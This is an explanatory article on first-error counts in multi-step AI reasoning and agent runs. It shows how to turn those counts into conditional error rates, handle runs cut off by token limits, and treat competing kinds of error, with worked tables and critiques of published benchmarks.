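# First-error counts in multi-step AI reasoning: what they measure and how to correct them

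## What is recorded when only the first error counts

When an AI system fails a multi-step task, a reviewer can read the record of the attempt and note the earliest mistake. Tallying these notes over many failures gives first-error counts, such as how many attempts first went wrong at step two, at step five, or through a bad tool call. Researchers use the notes as labels to train and test models that check reasoning, and engineers use the counts to decide what to repair next. The counts take fairly little work to collect, but they are easy to misread because they leave out every mistake after the first in each attempt.

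In an invented example, a model gets a sales table and has to find the average monthly revenue from April to June. The table gives 120, 150 and 180 thousand euros, so the right answer is 150 thousand. The model works in four steps.

| Step | What the model does | Verdict on a full reading | First-error record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Copies 120, 150 and 180 from the table | Right | Right |
| Plan | Decides to add the three figures and divide by four | Wrong | First error |
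| Calculate | Adds them to 440 instead of 450, divides by four, gets 110 | Wrong sum; the division follows the plan | Blank |
| Report | Gives the average as 110 thousand euros | Faithful to the calculation, wrong as an answer | Blank |

An annotator who marks only the first error writes down "Plan", from which a later reader can infer only that Read was right and Plan was wrong. The record omits the addition error. The bad plan did not cause that error, since the model had the correct three figures when it added them, so the error may well recur after an engineer fixes the planning. The record also omits that the model handled Report correctly, given the number it had.

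A *run* is one attempt at one task by a model or an agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands). The written record of a run is its *trace*. A *step* is any unit of the run that someone can judge right or wrong, such as one line of reasoning or one tool call. The *first error* is the earliest wrong step. A run has *reached* a step if it attempts that step with no error before it, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "reached". The run above reached Read and Plan, but it did not reach Calculate or Report, although it carried out both.

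The *first-error share* of a step is the fraction of failed runs whose first error occurs at that step. If 100 runs fail and 40 of them first go wrong at Plan, then Plan has a share of 40%. The same calculation works for a type of error, such as arithmetic slips. A share has a different denominator from a conditional error rate, which divides the number of errors at a step by the number of runs that reached it.

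### Where annotators stop at the first error

The convention took hold in work on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that gives incorrect information or that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. They then labelled every earlier step correct, and labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. The 9,856 step labels in their training set therefore look like a complete record, but annotators did not individually judge the steps after the first mistake.

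*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. For all but roughly 5% of those labels, the labeller's task ended at the first step marked negative, so any later steps were left blank. The team also chose which solutions to show labellers, favouring those with wrong answers that its reward model at the time rated highly. First-error shares computed from PRM800K therefore reflect that selection as well as where the model that wrote the solutions tends to make errors.

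Later work has kept this format. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution's labels as a string of ones that either runs to the end or stops at a single zero. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), the training label in the ordinary supervised method is the position of the first erroneous step.

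*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on predicting the same label. Twelve open models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. The model under test must return the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if every step is correct. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics supplied the reference labels, and three of at most five had to agree on each. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mainly because too few experts agreed.

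In ProcessBench's hardest subset, Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 solutions with a marked error still end in the right answer. A share computed over all 759 is therefore not a share of failed runs in the sense used here, and anyone who publishes such a figure has to state its denominator. Zheng and colleagues also plot where the errors fall and observe that a large proportion occur in the earlier steps, but they plot only first errors. As *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out, if the error rate is the same at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, which peaks at the first step and declines from there. So a model that is no worse at the start than at the end would also produce many early first errors.

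The practice has since spread to agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators find the first mistake in 2,518 long runs from software engineering, computer use and science. A step counts as a mistake only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task off any path that could still solve it.

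Engineers who build products on language models use a similar but less formal method. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, advise beginners to read at least 30 traces themselves, write a free-form note on the first failure in each, group the notes into categories and count the failures per category. The counts omit later failures if the notes record only the first one in each trace.

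Another entry in the same collection, *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, recommends arranging the counts in a *transition failure matrix*. Rows are the last state that succeeded, columns are the state where the first failure occurred, and each cell holds the number of runs that failed at that transition. The run in the table above would go in row Read, column Plan. In the entry's example, 12 failures occur between writing a database query (GenSQL) and executing it (ExecSQL), and 2 between choosing a tool (DecideTool) and a state named PlanCal. The entry uses these counts to decide where to investigate first, and they are adequate for that. They do not show that the agent is six times worse at the first transition than at the second, because the matrix omits successful transitions. The agent may have attempted ExecSQL far more often than PlanCal.

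The matrix adds information to a plain list of first errors when an agent can reach the same state by several routes, because the row records which route it took. If the steps always come in the same order, the rows are redundant, since the last successful state is just the step before the failure.

### Why they stop there

Most of these authors stop at the first error because they doubt that "right" and "wrong" have a settled meaning for later steps. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3. Each line of algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number.

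A case from their benchmark shows why steps after an error are hard to label. The task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, to get cos(−28°). The next step correctly turns this into cos 28° because cosine is an even function. The solution's final answer is therefore 28, but the correct value is 152. An annotator judging the evenness step must either give credit to part of a failed argument or mark valid trigonometry as wrong.

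Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, accept the consequence and label prefixes of a solution instead of single steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. This approach is consistent, but it measures whether the argument so far is sound rather than how well the model performed the latest step. Judging later steps separately is difficult but possible. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has rules for labelling later steps that distinguish inherited errors from new ones.

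Counting every error can also mean counting one fault several times. Husain and Shankar justify their advice by noting that upstream errors can cause downstream issues, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a single planning error that caused four visible defects. An analyst who tallied all of the defects would conclude that planning was a minor problem. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in the 6,967 mistakes they classified. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45.1% of the total, but only 35% of those action faults were fresh errors. The rest resulted from earlier ones. Language models judged which errors were fresh and which were consequential, and two of them agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.64), so the exact percentage is uncertain, though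 the overall pattern is believable.

This is a good argument against counting symptoms, but not against counting a later error that would have happened anyway, like the addition slip in the four-step run. Husain and Shankar do not use it that way. They recommend tagging the first failure "when beginning" and add that one can tag all independent failures where feasible.

Then there is cost. Lightman and colleagues reason that, where no easily checked answer exists, an annotator can only find out whether a solution is correct by looking for its first mistake. The location of that mistake therefore comes at little extra effort, and everything beyond it would be additional work. (They had a further reason, which was to keep a comparison between two training methods simple. It belongs to their experiment and is no help to someone who wants error statistics.)

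In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every failure in a run and then pick out the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. The work took 62.5 hours for 170 runs, or 20 to 24 minutes a run, which is a lot of time for a large set of runs but manageable for a sample. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, the annotators marked 295 failures. A first-error record would have held at most 44 of them. Many of the others were presumably consequences of earlier failures, but one cannot know how many without marking them.

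Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, defend the convention as more reliable. They record the first false step in each physics solution but do not try to identify the step most responsible for the final answer, because that would require a second, less reliable judgement about causes. They are right to separate the two, since the first error need not be the decisive error, the one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents went on to solve the task after 30.5% of first mistakes, and about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. A first-mistake analysis leaves out those failures entirely.

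Annotators can disagree about which step is the first false one. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models, and where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. One reason is that an error can surface later than it arises. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a step may look acceptable given the steps before it and become suspect only when the next step tries to build on it. An annotator who reads forward and stops at the first visible inconsistency will then mark the wrong step.

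The position of the first-error label also depends on the standard of correctness. The verifier in *LeanPRM* (2026) learned from labels that mark the first step without a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The stricter rule puts the first error earlier when a step is true but unproved. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly. First-error shares from two datasets are comparable only if both use the same standard.

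### Three reasons for a blank after the first error

Blanks after the first error can arise in three ways, and the difference decides what anyone can do about them.

Sometimes an error ends the run, so the later steps never happen. For example, an agent writes a malformed query, the database rejects it, and the surrounding program halts before the agent writes its report. The trace then contains no evidence of how well the agent reports, and more careful annotation can't supply it. Someone has to run the reporting step to find out.

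In other cases the model wrote the later steps, but nobody labelled them. For most of PRM800K, the team generated whole solutions in advance and the labellers stopped at the first negative step. An annotator can still label the remaining steps if the full text survives. Missing judgements are harder to notice when a rule has filled in the labels, as in the data of Uesato and colleagues, where every step after the first error is labelled "incorrect". Among solutions of equal length, the proportion of steps with that label can then only stay level or rise from one step to the next, whatever the model did. A reader who took those labels for separate judgements would conclude that models make more errors in later steps.

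In the remaining case, the model took the later steps on corrupted inputs. These steps are recorded and perhaps fully labelled, but they show the model in a situation it would not have faced if the earlier step had been right. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that gap may come from harder tasks, where errors cluster anyway, but the 40.4% still can't be used to estimate how the agent performs when its earlier work is sound. An early error can also make the model look more accurate on later steps, because a mistaken simplification sometimes leaves an easier problem, as it did for the solution that had only to remove a minus sign from inside a cosine.

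Supplying the missing labels may therefore leave a different gap, because many of them turn out to be for steps that started from wrong inputs. In the four-step run, the model had correct figures when it added 120, 150 and 180, so a label on that addition is ordinary evidence about its arithmetic. At Report, it had only the wrong figure, 110. A label there can show that the model passed that figure on faithfully, but not what it would have done with the correct one.

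## Turning first-error counts into error rates

Turning first-error counts into error rates also requires the number of runs that reached each step without an earlier error. Most evaluators can calculate this from data they already have.

Suppose an engineer gives the four-step sales task to a model 1,000 times, each time with a different table, and records the first error in each run.

| Step | Runs that reach it | First errors | First-error share (of 748 failures) | Conditional error rate | Runs still without an error |
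|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1,000 | 300 | 40% | 30% | 700 |
| Plan | 700 | 140 | 19% | 20% | 560 |
| Calculate | 560 | 140 | 19% | 25% | 420 |
| Report | 420 | 168 | 22% | 40% | 252 |

The model gets Report wrong in 40% of its attempts and Read wrong in 30%, but Read has by far the largest share of first errors. Report's share is smaller only because 580 of the 1,000 runs had gone wrong before reaching it. An engineer who ranked the steps by share would therefore start with Read. Plan and Calculate have 140 first errors each, but 700 runs attempted Plan and only 560 attempted Calculate, so their error rates are 20% and 25%.

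Write nₖ for the number of runs that reach step k, and dₖ for the number whose first error is at step k. The conditional error rate, which statisticians call the discrete-time hazard, is

hₖ = dₖ / nₖ

If every run that gets step k right goes on to the next step, then nₖ₊₁ = nₖ − dₖ, and the whole table follows from the first-error counts and the total number of runs. The fraction of runs with no error up to and including step k, called the survival, is a product:

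Sₖ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

The probability that a run has its first error at step k is the chance of reaching the step times the error rate there:

fₖ = Sₖ₋₁ × hₖ, with S₀ = 1

For Report, the chance of reaching the step is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42. Multiplying this by the step's error rate of 0.4 gives 0.168, which matches the 168 runs in the table. The first-error share is fₖ divided by the overall probability of failure, here 0.748, so it depends on the error rates at every step, not just step k.

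Error rates depend on the total number of runs as well as the shares. If the same 748 failures, with the same shares, came from 10,000 runs, the rates would be 3.0% for Read, 1.4% for Plan, 1.5% for Calculate and 1.8% for Report, so Read would be the weakest step after all. The two models have identical shares, so nobody could tell them apart using the shares alone. Computing rates among only the failed runs does not help, because every failed run that reaches the last step must fail there, which would give Report an error rate of 100%.

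Shares of first errors can sometimes show which of two steps has the higher error rate, even without counts of the runs that reached each step. When all runs follow the same sequence, a later step is never reached by more runs than an earlier one, so if more first errors fall at the later step, its error rate must be higher. If more fall at the earlier step, the shares alone don't show which rate is higher. Because every successful run reached every step, the numbers of runs reaching two steps can differ at most by the ratio of all runs to successful runs, which is about 4 for the first model and 1.08 for the second. Shares are therefore a fair guide to a model's weak steps if it rarely fails, but a poor one if it usually does.

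Agents often take different routes, and then the denominator for each transition has to be the number of runs that attempted it with no earlier error. In the transition failure matrix with 12 failures at one transition and 2 at another, both transitions would have an error rate of 10% if 120 such runs had attempted the first and 20 the second.

Shares and rates also differ in real data. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines methods that halt a model's reasoning once it seems to have an answer. Under most of these methods, the most common failure is stopping too soon. In another failure, "reasoning collapse", the method lets the model continue past a correct answer, and the model then goes wrong and doesn't recover. Continuing past a correct answer is rarer, but it can have a high failure rate when it happens.

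### How precise each rate is

Error rates for late steps are less certain because fewer runs reach those steps. For an error rate h measured over n attempts, the usual 95% margin is about 2 × √(h(1 − h)/n). Report's 40% comes from 420 attempts, so its margin is about 5 percentage points. If the engineer had made only 100 runs, about 42 would have reached Report, and the margin would be about 15 points. The 10-point gap between Read and Report would then have a margin of about 17 points, so the engineer could not tell which step was worse. Even if 42 runs attempt a late step and none gets it wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

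These margins assume that the runs are independent of each other. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks contain less information than one attempt at each of 1,000, because attempts at the same task resemble each other. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses ten responses to each of 2,787 mathematics questions from each of ten model configurations. To measure uncertainty, it resamples whole questions and keeps all the responses to a question together. The uncertainty in first-error rates from repeated runs needs to be measured the same way, by resampling whole tasks.

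### Runs that hit a limit

Some runs hit a limit on tokens, steps or time before they make an error or finish. Suppose that, of the 560 runs that got through Plan, 60 hit a token limit before starting Calculate. Of the 500 that do start it, 125 get it wrong, which is again 25%. The 60 stopped runs are *censored*, meaning that observation ended before they made an error or finished. They count as correct attempts at Read and Plan, but not as attempts at Calculate.

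| Treatment of the 60 runs | Read | Plan | Calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored before Calculate | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Counted as errors at Calculate | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Deleted from the data | 32% | 22% | 25% |

Counting the cut-offs as errors raises Calculate's error rate from 25% to 33% (185 of 560), and the engineer may look for arithmetic faults in 60 runs that did no arithmetic. Deleting the runs discards 60 correct readings and 60 correct plans, which makes the model look worse at reading and planning.

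With censoring, the number of runs reaching the next step is nₖ − dₖ − cₖ, where cₖ is the number cut off between the two steps. The survival product computed from these numbers is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is standard in medical statistics. In the example it still gives 25.2%, an estimate of the share of runs that would succeed without the limit. With the limit in place, 225 of the 1,000 runs succeed, so the relevant figure for anyone working under it is 22.5%.

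Runs stopped by a step or token limit can make up most of a failure count. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied these limits for an agent built on the model nemotron-3-ultra, in 18 passes over a set of 30 problems. A limit had stopped the agent in 59 of its 71 failures, and no pass contained more than one wrong answer.

A model that grades solutions can also run out of tokens, so a solution can lose its majority of approvals even though no judge rejected it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points this out and recomputes its scores with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval, which limits how much of the result the judges' token budget can explain. The same method works for cut-off runs. The error rate for Calculate would be 22% if all 60 cut-off runs would have got it right, and 33% if all would have got it wrong. Unlike the 25% estimate, these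 bounds don't depend on an assumption about the missing runs.

### When a cut-off is a sign of trouble

The 25% is right only if the 60 runs would have failed at Calculate as often as the 500 that went on. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) state a similar condition, that for a given task, the point where a run stops must be independent of the point where its outcome would have been settled. In their view, fixed step budgets and fixed compute budgets meet this condition, but a monitor that halts a run because it looks likely to fail does not.

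The monitor is a clear case, but a fixed token budget can also bias error rates by step, more than Raghu and colleagues allow. The limit comes at the same token in every run but at different steps. A run that spends 3,000 tokens going back and forth over its plan completes fewer steps before the limit than one that planned in 300, and it may well be more likely to get the calculation wrong.

Jiang and colleagues found signs of such a link. They limited each response to 4,096 tokens and estimated the rates at which responses still unfinished at each point reached correct and incorrect answers. In all ten configurations, the rate of correct answers rose early and then declined, and in several the rate of incorrect answers eventually overtook it. A response still unfinished near the limit is therefore often less likely to end in a correct answer than a typical response was at the start.

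The same data give a reason not to simply count cut-off responses as wrong. When the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models failed, they mostly gave wrong answers. The stronger models (Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and one of the Gemma models) more often failed by not finishing their responses. A single count of failures would hide that difference.

An annotator should read a cut-off run before calling it censored, as one of the printed responses shows. The question asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. The response tries small primes one by one and is still working on 43 when it hits the limit. By then it has stated that 2019⁸ leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 43, but the remainder is 41. Either remainder rules out 43 as a factor, but under a strict standard the mistake is still a first error, so the run counts as an error at that step and not as censored.

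Earlier faults may be common in runs that reach a limit. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looks at 60 runs by a coding agent, 44 of which hit the step limit. It estimates when each run lost its chance of success by having the agent continue repeatedly from intermediate points. Only 9 of the 60 runs kept that chance until the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of budget. So at least 35 of the 44 runs that hit the limit had lost it earlier.

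A larger token budget would not necessarily make such runs succeed. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed, while another did so on 19% and usually gave up long before. To test whether a larger budget would help the first model, the researchers recomputed its results under smaller simulated limits, counting a success only if the run had used no more tokens than the limit allowed. If hardly any successes come just before the limit, few are likely to come just after it. The results suggested that the budget was not the main constraint.

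An analyst should therefore mark any error that occurs before a run is cut off, treat cut-off runs with no earlier error as censored, and report the number of censored runs at each step along with the two bounds. If the model itself ended the run by causing a crash, issuing a command that the surrounding program cannot parse, or deciding to give up, the analyst should count that action as an error.

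### A hazard model fitted to agent runs

The tables so far treat all runs alike. A regression can estimate both the error rate at each step and how that rate varies with the model or the prompt. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted one to 84,540 runs by eight models. Their task imitates the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes one marshmallow, which ends the run. An agent that waits to the end gets two. The event they model, taking the marshmallow, is a lapse in following through rather than a reasoning error, but no annotator has to judge it.

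To fit the model, they turn each run into one row of data per step reached. A run that ends at step 5 contributes four rows marked 0 and one marked 1. A run that waits throughout contributes 20 zeros. A logistic regression on these rows then estimates

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

where αₜ is a separate baseline for each step t, and X describes the model and the experimental condition. Without X, the regression returns exactly the ratios dₖ/nₖ from the table.

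The coefficients translate into odds ratios. Giving the agent a child's persona instead of an adult's multiplied the odds of taking the marshmallow at any given step by 8.65, so a rate of 1% would become about 8%. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by a factor of 1.10. Letting agents see what their peers did made no detectable difference.

These agents failed unusually often at the first step. On average, 6.2% of runs failed there and 17.6% failed at some point, so the first step accounts for about 35% of the failures. A constant error rate that gave the same total would be about 1% per step and would put only 5% or 6% of the failures at the first step.

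The average does not show the large differences between models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe nearly flat curves for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, an early spike for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Their pooled regression uses the same step baselines for every model, so it can shift a model's curve up or down but cannot change its shape. To find the step at which a particular model is weak, an analyst needs separate baselines for that model or a table like the first one.

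### Whether errors come early

Several papers that plot first errors conclude that models tend to go wrong near the start. The comparison they need is with a model that is equally unreliable at every step. If the error rate is h throughout a task of K steps, the fraction of first errors that fall in the first m steps is

(1 − (1 − h)ᵐ) / (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

For a task of 40 steps, the first 30% is 12 steps.

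| Error rate at every step | Runs that finish without an error | First errors in the first 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 34% |
| 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 15% | 0.15% | 86% |

The middle column matters because the success rate limits which constant error rate is plausible. If a fraction p of runs succeed and the error rate is constant, then (1 − p^0.3)/(1 − p) of the first errors occur in the first 30% of the task, however many steps it has.

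Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, report that over 85% of failure onsets occur in the first 30% of the reasoning. They studied a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. They split the reasoning in each run at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, with human checks. A segment is invalid if it introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. An onset is an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one, so a run can have several, and the 85% is a share of onsets, not of runs. In 43.5% of runs, exactly one segment was invalid.

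Zhu and colleagues infer that early, local deviations drive failure, rather than difficulty that builds up evenly. That does not follow from the 85%, since a constant error rate of 15% per segment over 40 segments would produce the same figure. But at that rate almost no run would succeed, and in their main experiments the same model solved 57% of the AMC problems, 20% of AIME 2024 and 13.3% of AIME 2025. If all runs on a test had the same constant error rate, those success rates would put only 36%, 48% and 52% of first errors in the first 30% of the run. Part of the gap between these figures and 85% may come from differences between problems, if most of the failures come from problems the model hardly ever solves.

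Another part probably comes from how they measure position. They divide the position of an onset by the total length of the run, and they report that wrong runs are much longer than right ones and grow mostly after the onset. An error at segment 12 is 30% of the way through a run of 40 segments, but 15% of the way through if the run continues to segment 80. Suppose the error rate is 5% in each of the 40 segments that the problem requires, and every run that goes wrong continues to segment 80. The first 30% of a wrong run is then 24 segments long and contains 81% of the first errors, compared with 53% if wrong runs ended at segment 40. The success rate in this example is 13%, about what the model achieved on AIME 2025. So a constant error rate and a doubling in length come close to the published figure, even if the model is no more likely to make an error early on.

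A token limit complicates this further. The main experiments allowed 10,000 tokens, and the average response on AIME 2024 used 8,900, so many wrong runs probably ended at the limit. The length of those runs then depends more on the limit than on the problem. It would be better to number segments from the start of each run, keep the correct runs in the denominator, and compute the error rate at each segment. Zhu and colleagues' segment labels would be enough for this if they also cover the correct runs.

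*ARCHER* (2026), a study of small language models that use tools, also divides the position of the first error by the total number of steps, and interprets a higher value as staying correct for longer. But an agent that makes its first error at step 3 scores 1 if it stops there and 0.25 if it continues to step 12.

The 60 coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* show a milder early concentration. The median run lost its task 27% of the way through. Most of the runs were 100 steps long, and at that length a constant 2% chance of losing the task at each step would put the median in about the same place. But nine runs lost the task at the last step, where a constant chance predicts fewer than one.

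*seqBench* (2025), a benchmark that varies the number of logical steps in its problems, gives better evidence of trouble at early steps. If the error rate were constant, a first error at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-step problem and a 200-step problem. Longer problems would only add chances for late errors, so the average first error should come later as problems get longer. In seqBench it comes earlier, so the models seem to make more mistakes at the same early step when more steps remain.

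Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, with first errors most common at steps 3 to 5. They take this as support for the hypothesis that initial divergences are the main cause of failure. They wrote 150 mathematics problems, each with an outline of the 2 to 10 assertions (4.65 on average) that a solution needs. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the steps.

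If anything, this counts against the hypothesis. If the error rate were constant, first errors would peak at step 1. No more runs reach step 4 than step 1, so a higher count of first errors at step 4 means a higher error rate there. Step 4 is also not obviously early, since the average outline has fewer than five steps. The count may decline after step 5 only because fewer solutions have a sixth or seventh step. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues also computed conditional error rates from the same solutions, and those are a better basis for a claim about where the models are weak.

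They use the rates to set a penalty in their scoring formula. The formula deducts the full 5 points for a first error at step 1, and the deduction shrinks in proportion to the running total of the error rates at earlier steps. Because that total never decreases, the formula penalises earlier errors at least as heavily as later ones, whatever the rates are. Even if the error rate were the same at all 25 steps the formula covers, the penalty would fall in a straight line. The penalty schedule is based on a decision to treat early errors as worse, so it is not evidence that they are.

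In tool-using agents, the position of the first error depends strongly on the task. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had experts label every step in 1,000 runs by five models, with 250 runs from each of four existing benchmarks. A step is one message from the agent, which may include a tool call. Many first errors occur at step 1 in HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and in GAIA, which involves web research. The agent often writes an invalid tool call or fails to find a workable search strategy. In τ²-Bench, a set of long conversations with simulated users, first errors tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request.

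Run lengths explain part of this contrast. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many of the 250 runs in each set were long enough to include a given step.

| Benchmark | Runs with at least 4 steps | At least 8 steps | At least 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83 | 18 | 6 |
| GAIA | 151 | 59 | 20 |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool use) | 239 | 181 | 31 |
| τ²-Bench | 249 | 227 | 54 |

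These numbers are upper limits on how many runs reached each step without an earlier error, because some had already gone wrong. Only 18 HotpotQA runs have an eighth step, so first errors that late would be rare even if the agents were very unreliable at that point. An error rate for step 16 of HotpotQA would be based on at most six runs. All 250 runs in each set attempt step 1, so dividing the first errors at that step by 250 gives its conditional error rate directly. These rates are comparable across the four benchmarks, but the shares of first errors that fall at step 1 are not, because short runs have few later steps where a first error could occur.

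Dividing by total length would distort the comparison further. Failed runs are longer than successful ones in three of the benchmarks (5.2 steps against 2.7 in HotpotQA, for example). In BFCL they are shorter (9.6 steps against 11.5), which Fan and colleagues attribute to a rule that ends a round as soon as the agent sends a message without a tool call. Two agents with the same error rate at every step could appear to fail early in one benchmark and late in another only because the benchmarks end failed runs differently.

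Early stopping also distorts the simplest alternative, the proportion of all steps that are correct. Of the five models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest success rate but a relatively high proportion of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before making more errors. Conditional error rates avoid this distortion because they exclude all steps after the first error.

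## Comparing kinds of error when only one can come first

Engineers often count first errors by kind as well as by step, because a fix usually targets one kind of error, such as misread inputs or badly formatted answers. A kind that can occur only late in a run gets a low count, as a late step does, because many runs have already gone wrong by then.

Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times. It can misread the input only at the start, and does so in 30% of runs. In the middle, it makes various other errors at a rate of 40%. It can make a formatting error only at the end, again at a rate of 30%.

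| Kind of error | Runs that reach the stage | First errors | Share of 706 failures | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 1,000 | 300 | 42% | 30% |
| Other | 700 | 280 | 40% | 40% |
| Formatting | 420 | 126 | 18% | 30% |

The model is as prone to formatting errors as to misreading, yet the log contains more than twice as many misreadings. The same effect distorts comparisons between models. A second model that misread more of its inputs, 60%, but was otherwise identical would have only 72 formatting errors in its log. Someone comparing the two logs might conclude that the second model was better at formatting.

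Statisticians call this a *competing risks* problem. Several kinds of event can happen to the same unit, but the data record only the first. Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006) traces the subject to 1760, when Daniel Bernoulli tried to separate the risk of dying from smallpox from the risk of dying from other causes.

### The rate of each kind and its cumulative incidence

In the first example, each kind of error has its own stage, but more than one kind can also be possible at the same step. Suppose an agent makes three tool calls in a row, and at each one it can pick the wrong tool or give the right tool a wrong argument.

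| Call | Runs that reach it | First error: wrong tool | First error: wrong argument | Rate, wrong tool | Rate, wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 750 | 75 | 75 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 600 | 30 | 120 | 5% | 20% |
| Total | | 305 | 245 | | |

The conditional rate of kind j at step k counts only the first errors of that kind, dⱼₖ, among the nₖ runs that reach the step:

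hⱼₖ = dⱼₖ / nₖ

At a given step, the denominator is the same for every kind of error, because a first error of any kind removes a run from the count. The rates for all kinds therefore add up to the step's overall error rate, which here is 25% at the first and third calls and 20% at the second.

*Cumulative incidence* is the fraction of all runs, failed or not, whose first error is of a given kind. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, calculate it in two stages. They first work out the survival Sₖ, counting events of every kind. Then they multiply the rate of the kind of interest at each point by the survival just before it, and add up the products:

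Fⱼ = S₀ × hⱼ₁ + S₁ × hⱼ₂ + S₂ × hⱼ₃ + …

For wrong arguments this gives 1 × 5% + 0.75 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 24.5%, which matches the 245 runs in the table. If nothing cuts a run short, we can just divide 245 by 1,000. If some runs hit a token limit, we need the longer calculation, because we have to remove those runs from the denominators without counting them as errors.

The two kinds have the same three rates in opposite order, yet wrong tools account for 60 more first errors. First-error counts are misleading in this way only if the kinds tend to occur at different points in a run. If wrong tools were twice as common as wrong arguments at every call, they would also account for twice as many first errors, however many runs had already failed. An analyst who has only a list of first errors by kind should therefore ask whether some kinds tend to occur early in a run and others late.

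An error rate's denominator should also be limited to runs that could have made that error. If 100 of the 600 runs at the third call query a database, and 20 of those write a faulty query, the error rate for queries is 20%. Dividing by all 600 gives about 3%, which is the right figure for calculating the cumulative incidence but a poor measure of how well the agent writes queries.

### Why other errors are not ordinary censoring

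In the first example, 12.6% of the runs in the log have a formatting error as their first error. Analysts who know the Kaplan–Meier method may overstate this share by treating every error of another kind as censoring. They would remove the 300 misreadings and the 280 other errors from the denominator, find 126 formatting errors among the remaining 420 runs, and report that 30% of runs have a formatting error.

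The same treatment gives 30% for misreading and 40% for other errors. The three figures add up to 100%, but 294 of the 1,000 runs succeed, so the figures can't all be fractions of the same runs. The cumulative incidences are 30%, 28% and 12.6%, which add up to the 70.6% of runs that fail.

Satagopan and colleagues show the difference with records of 755 patients who had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that can lead to blood cancer. One patient had not developed cancer when last seen alive at 509 months of age, and another died at 522 months without developing it. The Kaplan–Meier method treats both as censored, although only the living patient could still develop cancer. Similarly, a run that hits a token limit might have made a formatting error as its first error if it had continued, but a formatting error can no longer come first in a run that has already misread its input.

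The figure of 30% is still correct for some purposes. Four numbers describe formatting errors in this example, and each answers a different question.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 126 / 706 | What fraction of the failed runs went wrong first through formatting? |
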